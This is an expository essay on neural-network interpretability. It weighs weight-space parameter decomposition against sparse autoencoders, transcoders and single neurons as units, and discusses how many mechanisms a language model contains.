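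The number of subcomponents behind a single prediction depends heavily on the test used. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With all but six subcomponents turned off, the probability rises to 0.895. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb "lost". But an adversary that can turn the other subcomponents back on can push the probability below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for a set that could withstand an adversary, they got 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

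It is suspicious that six subcomponents do better than the whole model, because the choice of which parts to keep contains information about the answer, just as the masks for a random network contained most of the information about its tasks. The helper network that makes this choice during decomposition has about 540 million weights, based on its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Testing with random and adversarial multipliers limits how much of the computation the helper can take over, but the test with six subcomponents has no such safeguard.

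### Penalties, rare mechanisms and repeated runs

As with the toy network's groups of eight circuits, VPD could merge mechanisms whose sum is still a rank-one matrix. If the model needs one such mechanism on 250 of every 1,000 tokens and another on a different 250, the basic penalty is 500 whether or not VPD merges them.

The further penalty, which favors keeping them apart, is s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent needed on s tokens. It is 4,484 for the merged subcomponent and 3,986 in total for the two separate ones, only 11% less. The researchers choose how much weight the penalty gets in training. Bushnaq and colleagues report that giving it too little weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more unrelated jobs. They settled on the penalty's form largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

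Some mechanisms are probably still merged. One of the six subcomponents in the princess example responds to female names and other words about women, but it also responds in unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. By the standard of separate use, it may be two or more mechanisms.

Other features of the method make the count too high. A mechanism that spans several matrices has at least one subcomponent in each. For example, one subcomponent in the second layer's attention and two in the third layer's all respond to opening angle brackets, and a clustering step groups them into one parameter component. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step, because single subcomponents were usually easy enough to interpret, and they did not tune it carefully. The step can only group parts that the model needs at the same token, so it would miss a circuit that starts at one token and continues at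 the next.

The count also depends on the data. A mechanism that the model needs on one token in ten million falls below the survival threshold. But the model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so such a mechanism would have been useful more than 5,000 times. In the experiments with fictional biographies, 100 to 1,000 appearances were enough for models to store a fact.

VPD's count of 10,000 surviving subcomponents could leave out many memorised facts. At 2 bits per weight, the decomposed matrices could hold 57 million bits, enough for 2.8 million facts of 20 bits each. Nobody has shown that this model stores anything like that many, and a look-up procedure could treat them all as data. But if each fact counts as a mechanism, the total could be almost 300 times VPD's, though there would still be ten weights for every fact.

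The maximum number of subcomponents seems to matter much less. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original maximum, up to about 156,000. The number in use and the loss both stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that the count reflects something about the model, though a different penalty might still give a different stable number.

The researchers also repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is far above the 0.01 for subcomponents before training, but much too low for the runs to have found the same parts. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the number of parts may be fairly definite even though the parts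 themselves differ between decompositions.

### Dictionaries with no natural size

Most attempts to take large models apart have worked with activations instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes a layer's activations on each token as a sum of a few entries. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to approximate a layer's output from its input. Either dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons.

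Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4. Replacing that layer's activations with the autoencoder's version reduced GPT-4's performance to the level it had reached after 10% of its training. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so we can't calculate the number of entries per neuron or per weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries for the four-layer model, or 1.3 and 10 entries per neuron in a single layer. An entry that reads one direction and writes one takes 1,536 numbers, so the transcoders have about 6 million and 49 million numbers. Both are larger than the two matrices they imitate, which together have 4.7 million weights.

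The information bound on what the network's weights can specify does not apply to a dictionary that has its own weights. Such a dictionary can learn distinctions from the text that the network never uses separately, so the number of dictionary entries does not measure the number of mechanisms in the network.

The number of entries also doesn't approach a fixed total as dictionaries get larger. A small dictionary might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas in lists, commas in code and full stops after abbreviations. This is called feature splitting. It can continue until every training example has its own entry, because narrower entries let the dictionary describe each example with fewer of them. The researcher sets where it stops by choosing the dictionary's size.

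Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by comparing the directions that the entries write to. In the 4,000-entry transcoder, 57.0% of the entries in use had more than one close match in the 32,000-entry one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest.

The second figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents differ so much between runs that many may have no close match, and a subcomponent without a match cannot count as split. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little splitting. If VPD replaced one mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one as needed, the test would turn the others back on and the output would be far too large.

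Dictionaries find the same parts more consistently between runs than VPD does. Transcoders trained in the usual way had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, compared with about 0.5 for VPD, counting only the directions each uses. But this consistency is for dictionaries of a given size, and they have no definite total, whereas VPD's total is steadier.

### Neurons with one main job

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) rejected neurons as a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. If that is right, a neuron takes part in several mechanisms, and there could be far more mechanisms than neurons.

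Evidence from 2026 makes neurons look much simpler. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable role. In recent language models a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

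By this estimate, a typical neuron has about two jobs, one for each pole. If the same were true of the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, its 12,288 neurons would have about 24,600 jobs, and the model would have more than 1,100 weights per job. Each neuron has 768 weights coming in and 768 going out, so it would need about 1,500 jobs to reach one job per weight. Neurons in larger models have even more weights. Even if Cammarata's estimate is ten times too low, the number of jobs is still far below the number of weights.

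The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and, as training continued, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This could be counted as one job with offshoots or as three jobs. The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones, different neurons specialised in particular cars. Cammarata's explanation is that a network short of neurons uses broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. If that holds generally, the number of mechanisms would grow with the number of neurons, and networks would leave much of their capacity for superposition unused.

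In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied what neurons do within circuits in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles. Modes are closer to mechanisms than topics are, because they depend on how the network uses a neuron and not only on the texts that activate it.

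In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers.

The words "at once" limit what this implies about mechanisms. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds only one concept, but it helps to recall two unrelated facts. It belongs to at least two mechanisms if each fact counts as a mechanism, but only one if the mechanism is "promote John".

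Look-ups with the same answer, such as "Paris", might share neurons, and the John neuron is a real example of such sharing. It shows that a neuron with one clear output can serve many facts, so finding that neurons have single jobs does not set a limit on the number of facts per neuron. A single fact can also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

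How many neurons a model uses at a time is also in dispute. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger, but the number rose. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

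In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens before they reach the neurons. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. That check did not include the model Tigges and colleagues studied, and none of these results test Cammarata's 90% directly.

In the packing constructions, doubling the number of circuits that run at once reduces the number that fit by at least half. If larger models use more neurons because they run more circuits at once, they can fit fewer circuits into shared neurons than their width alone would suggest.

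## What the counts imply for analysing activations or weights

Some researchers take the limit on mechanisms as a reason to analyse a network's weights instead of its activations. A layer can represent far more features than it has neurons, so there is no obvious limit to how long a list of its features could be. The number of weights does limit a list of independent mechanisms, because these cannot vastly outnumber the weights. If each mechanism is also a direction in the space of weights, the list needs at most as many directions as that space has dimensions.

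According to a footnote in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the number of components "seems in theory capped" below the number of parameters. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) concludes that an activation dictionary can always grow, but there is a limit to how simple and how rarely used components can become when they have to add up to the network's weights.

### How far the limit reaches

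Measuring capacity in bits changes the premise only slightly. If each weight holds 3.6 bits and each mechanism takes at least one bit to specify, a network can have at most 3.6 independent mechanisms per weight. The number of features that can fit, however, grows exponentially with the network's width.

The comparison with features isn't entirely fair, though, because a feature that a later layer uses separately needs weights to pick it out, and those weights take up bits too. The number of features a network actually uses is therefore limited for the same reason as the number of mechanisms. In the universal AND, for example, the next layer could use only a tiny fraction of the ANDs that can be read from the activations. The endless lists of features come from counting everything that can be read.

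Knowing that the number of components is finite also doesn't identify them. Any two directions that aren't parallel can serve as the axes of a plane, and a space with billions of dimensions allows far more choices of axes. VPD, for example, found quite different subcomponents from different random starting points.

Even with this limit, a model with 8 billion weights could still have 8 billion mechanisms. A person who spent a minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 67,000 years to examine them all. The limit is also too high to rule out even the largest activation dictionaries, such as the one with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4.

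The low density found in practice is much more encouraging. If the same model had one subcomponent for every 2,839 weights, as VPD found, it would have about 2.8 million subcomponents, which would take 23 years to analyse. This estimate extrapolates from one small model, but it depends little on the theoretical ceiling.

### Three associations in two dimensions

The count depends on the choice of unit, as a 2 × 2 matrix can show. Three colour directions, red, green and blue, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The matrix turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. Its top row is (−1/2, −√3/2) and its bottom row is (√3/2, −1/2). No ReLU follows it.

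An activation dictionary can describe this with three entries. Each entry takes the dot product of the input with one colour's direction, applies a ReLU, and writes the next colour's direction. For pure red, only the red entry is active, and it writes green. Each entry has two numbers for reading and two for writing, so the dictionary has twelve numbers, while the matrix has only four.

The matrix cannot store three independent associations. The colour directions add up to zero, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so a matrix that turns red into green and green into blue must also turn blue into red. It only rotates the plane by 120°.

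Two rank-one pieces are enough to build this rotation. One reads the first coordinate and writes the matrix's first column, and the other reads the second coordinate and writes the second column. Green and blue need both pieces. Any other pair of perpendicular reading directions would work as well, so it makes more sense to group the two pieces into one component, the matrix itself.

| Description of the rotation | Units | Numbers to write down | Units needed for pure green | Do the units add up to the matrix? |
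| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary with one entry per colour | 3 | 12 | 1 | No |
| Rank-one pieces | 2 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| One component of rank two | 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights does not keep the list of pieces short. For example, a thousand evenly spaced hues can each have a rank-one piece that turns the hue by 120° at 1/500 of full strength, and these pieces add up exactly to the rotation matrix. But nearly all of them must be present for any input, because a hue's own piece supplies only 1/500 of the output. Requiring the network to work with only a few pieces at a time therefore rules out this list.

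A ReLU after the matrix can change the number of mechanisms. In the original colour network, a 3 × 2 matrix feeds three output neurons, one per colour. The matrix is the exact sum of three rank-one pieces, each holding the weights into one output neuron. When the input is red, the green and blue pieces produce −1/2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so removing or weakening either piece doesn't change the output. This matrix also has rank two, but it has three mechanisms, as many as the dictionary has entries. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports the same result for trained networks of this design, with one component for each feature.

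### When a longer list gives a shorter description

The rotation seems to favour weights, since four numbers replace twelve. But a description of a network also has to specify what it does on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes counting log₂ C bits to name one active component out of C, plus α bits per rank to record its state.

With α = 8 bits per number, the rotation takes 16 bits per input because it produces two numbers. For a single colour, the dictionary takes 1.6 bits to name the active entry and 8 to record its strength, or 9.6 in total. Writing down the units takes 32 bits for the rotation matrix and 96 for the dictionary, so the dictionary gives the shorter description overall after about ten single-colour inputs.

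It does so by relying on colours arriving one at a time, which is a property of the data, not of the matrix. If red and green arrive together, the matrix rotates the mixture correctly, but the dictionary gives an output at half strength.

The same bit counts determine when two rank-one pieces should count as one mechanism. Merging them saves log₂ C bits whenever both are active, but adds α bits when only one is. With 10,000 components and α = 8, merging reduces the total number of bits if both pieces are active at least 38% of the time that either one is. With α = 32, the threshold rises to 71%. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, and as α grows, every component ends up with rank one. The number of mechanisms therefore depends on the α a researcher chooses.

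### Structure in the data and structure in the model

The dictionary's advantage on single colours is an example of a general problem. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post written at Apollo Research, argues that studying each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the activations, instead of features of the model, which are the ones its computations use.

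Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If the data lie on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in the activations even though nothing in the model uses it. Real text contains far more regularities than a model of limited size can learn, and many of them will still appear in its activations.

Even when the model uses a pattern, a dictionary may divide it differently than the model does. In the post's example, one layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe each object with one entry, such as "red square", or with two, such as "red" and "square". Training for sparsity favours the single entry. The authors note in a comment that this preference can reverse. If three features from each of two groups are active at once, there are nine combinations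 but only six separate features, so separate entries are sparser. In both cases, the sparser description isn't necessarily the one the later layers use.

Computation also produces directions in activation space that later layers don't use. A layer might use ten neurons to approximate x² and then pass on one weighted sum of their activations. Nine perpendicular directions also vary with x, but they don't affect the output. This is easy to spot with a single function, but with 80,000 such functions sharing 40,000 neurons, a dictionary would probably find many directions that look related to a function but that later layers don't use. One commenter pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations reveals the right direction in the simple case. It does so because it contains information about the later computation.

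These problems are a reason to define features by what the model does with them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests defining a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat" would then be a feature if the network has a mechanism for cats, but "cat or car" would not be one unless some mechanism deals with both. Sharkey concludes that computations are more fundamental than representations. Shared mechanisms may also explain why a dictionary's directions for related concepts are similar. The direction for Einstein might resemble those for other physicists because the network later applies the same physics-related mechanisms to all of them.

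Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, found the argument less distinctive because its key paragraphs made much the same case when Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation". Researchers who study activations also care whether their features affect the computation. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the earlier ideas and mainly tries to fix their known problems.

### What defenders of activations and neurons reply

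Several commenters on the Apollo post thought its examples did not justify its title. One argued that a layer's activations are a relatively simple space containing everything the rest of the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a very good place to start. If a dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can add their effects to recover the effect of "red". On this view, knowing which concepts a model represents is valuable even if the model divides them differently.

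The authors answered that the same defence applies to raw neurons, which describe the activations without error. Finding the model's features from them is the whole task, and it takes information about later layers. They agreed that the post's argument was not conclusive, which is why its title includes "may".

The post also targets only some kinds of activation analysis. It excludes transcoders, and autoencoders trained on the model's final output, because both use some information about the computation. A commenter doubted that this is enough, arguing that if a layer only rotates a curve, a transcoder will still learn a separate entry for each segment, as the dictionary above does for each hue. The authors agreed that the standard versions have this weakness.

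Neurons are underrated as a unit of analysis. A neuron is also a unit in weight space, since it reads one direction and writes another, and the neurons in a plain layer together account for exactly that layer's weights. Neurons take no training to find and don't change from one analysis to the next. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* rejects a neuron-by-neuron description as accurate but unnecessarily long, and made of parts that mix unrelated jobs. The 2026 findings that most neurons have one main job weaken the second objection. The main drawbacks of neurons are that they leave out attention and that a neuron with one output, such as "John", can serve several unrelated facts.

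A layer's features may not form a dictionary. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq questions the assumption that a layer's activations are a sum of its features. Suppose the direction for "elephant" is the sum of the directions for "large", "grey" and other attributes. One circuit recalls facts about elephants, and another compares sizes. The network then uses both "elephant" and "large", but a sum that included "elephant" and all its attributes would count each attribute twice. A dictionary can therefore include either "elephant" or the full set of attributes, but researchers could find both by examining what each circuit reads.

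### Whether mechanisms add up

Mechanisms might also fail to sum to the network's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls the idea that they do the "assumption of parameter linearity" and leaves whether it holds in real networks as an empirical question.

Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. If they are separate, some setting of the weights should run A and B without C, another should run A alone, and so on for every combination. Linearity also requires that the weights for all three equal the weights for A and B plus the weights for C.

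A shared bias can break this rule. Suppose the bias has to cancel 0.1 of interference for every pair of mechanisms in the network. It should be 0 with one mechanism, −0.1 with two and −0.3 with three, because three mechanisms form three pairs. The biases that the three mechanisms need separately add up to 0 rather than the required −0.3. One could still remove C cleanly by adjusting the bias, but the size of the adjustment depends on how many other mechanisms are present, so subtracting a fixed component wouldn't work.

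The constructions that pack circuits into a network suggest that linearity is possible, since their weights are largely a sum with one term per circuit. There is less evidence from trained networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that removing a random half of the components barely changed the output as long as the relevant ones stayed. But the network tested was the compressed-computation model, and later work found that it was probably not computing in superposition. In the language model that VPD decomposed, removing components at random did modest damage, while removing carefully chosen ones did severe damage. A flawed decomposition, noise from inactive circuits or a failure of linearity could each produce that result.

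Memory is a more practical objection, since a full component takes as much of it as the whole model. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights N, the total memory grows like N², which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives as the very worst case. Storing the 38,912 subcomponents allowed in VPD as full vectors would have taken about 1.1 trillion numbers, while storing them as rank-one pieces takes about 121 million. But someone then has to group pieces from different matrices into whole mechanisms, a step that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* left to future work.

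Some networks may not decompose into smaller components. In Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey discusses small networks trained on modular addition or on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. These might use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case attribution-based parameter decomposition would return the original network as a single component. Sharkey accepts this consequence and expects language models to be different.

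Another objection is that weights don't contain the values a model is working with. Anthropic compares weights to a program's instructions and activations to its variables, and argues that one can understand a weight only through the activations it connects. If a story introduces a detective called Mary, her name is in the activations, not the weights. Weight-based methods use activations to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how strongly each input matches the direction that a subcomponent reads, so they could see that a name-copying mechanism is active. To find out which name it copies, they would still have to interpret the activations.

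Good units may also not be countable. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the idea that every mechanism can be usefully described as a list of directions with specific functions. The 120° rotation, for example, treats every hue alike, so it has no right number of hue features, although it is clearly one rule.

Mechanisms may also be used to different degrees. VPD mostly classifies each subcomponent as needed or not, but some affect the output much more than others. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the yes/no decision with a scale, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account of a prediction or a long, exact one. The number of mechanisms in use would then depend on how accurate the account has to be.

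### Which unit suits which purpose

A direction in activation space is the natural choice for monitoring a concept. In the simplest version, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains, researchers average a model's activations over many contexts that involve cats, then check whether later activations point in a similar direction. This requires neither a complete list of features nor a theory of mechanisms. The main risk is that a probe can detect something the model never uses. That matters a lot for predicting what the model will do, but hardly at all for finding out what a text is about. A useful check is to change the activations along the direction and see how the output responds.

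Editing is harder, partly because the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0.6, 0.8). To read "cat" without picking up any "dog", a probe needs the direction (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to the activations would raise "cat" by 1.56 and lower "dog" by 0.94, while adding (1, 0) would raise "cat" by 1 and leave "dog" unchanged. Even an edit that produces the right output can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations in a chosen subspace can work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

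A permanent edit has to change the weights, and there is some direct evidence that weight-space units can help with this. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons. By adding a multiple of the output vector for the letter "o" to the direction the subcomponent writes, they made the model predict "o" in those places. They also trained LoRAs, small low-rank additions to the weights, on 10 or 947 examples of the desired change. The hand edit performed worse than LoRA, and they say they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. Hand editing is most promising when suitable training examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the edit. Replacing a whole block, without dividing it into mechanisms, has worked well for editing facts in one-layer transformers.

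Units that add up to a model's weights have an advantage for listing all of its mechanisms. Sharkey points out that such a list can't leave a mechanism out entirely, since anything missing would show up as a difference between the sum and the original weights. At worst, the list divides the mechanisms badly. VPD tracks this difference. Leaving the difference out raises the loss only slightly, but that rise is equivalent to undoing the last 18% of the model's training. Neurons leave no difference at all in the layers they cover, but neither list is guaranteed to divide the mechanisms correctly.

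Weight-space units should in principle also help predict behaviour on new data, because the weights stay the same when the data change. An activation dictionary may have no suitable entry for an unfamiliar kind of input. But researchers also use data to find the weight-space units. Sharkey says in the interview that a good method should give the same decomposition on a model's training text and on altered versions of that text, but he expects any method to fail if the alterations are extreme enough.

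The closest evidence is a comparison between VPD and transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four plain layers of their model at once and measured the rise in loss. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, under three ways of counting parts. This clear advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both VPD and transcoders on a range of objectives. The transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on, while VPD did not. This shows that VPD is robust to a change in the test objective, but it doesn't show whether VPD is robust to a change in the text.

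A list of units is also not enough to predict a model's output. If two explanations each name the mechanisms involved in processing one input, the two sets of mechanisms combined should still give the right output for both inputs. VPD's removal tests target this property, but Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough to have it. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function connecting them, so nobody can calculate an output from a graph without running the model.
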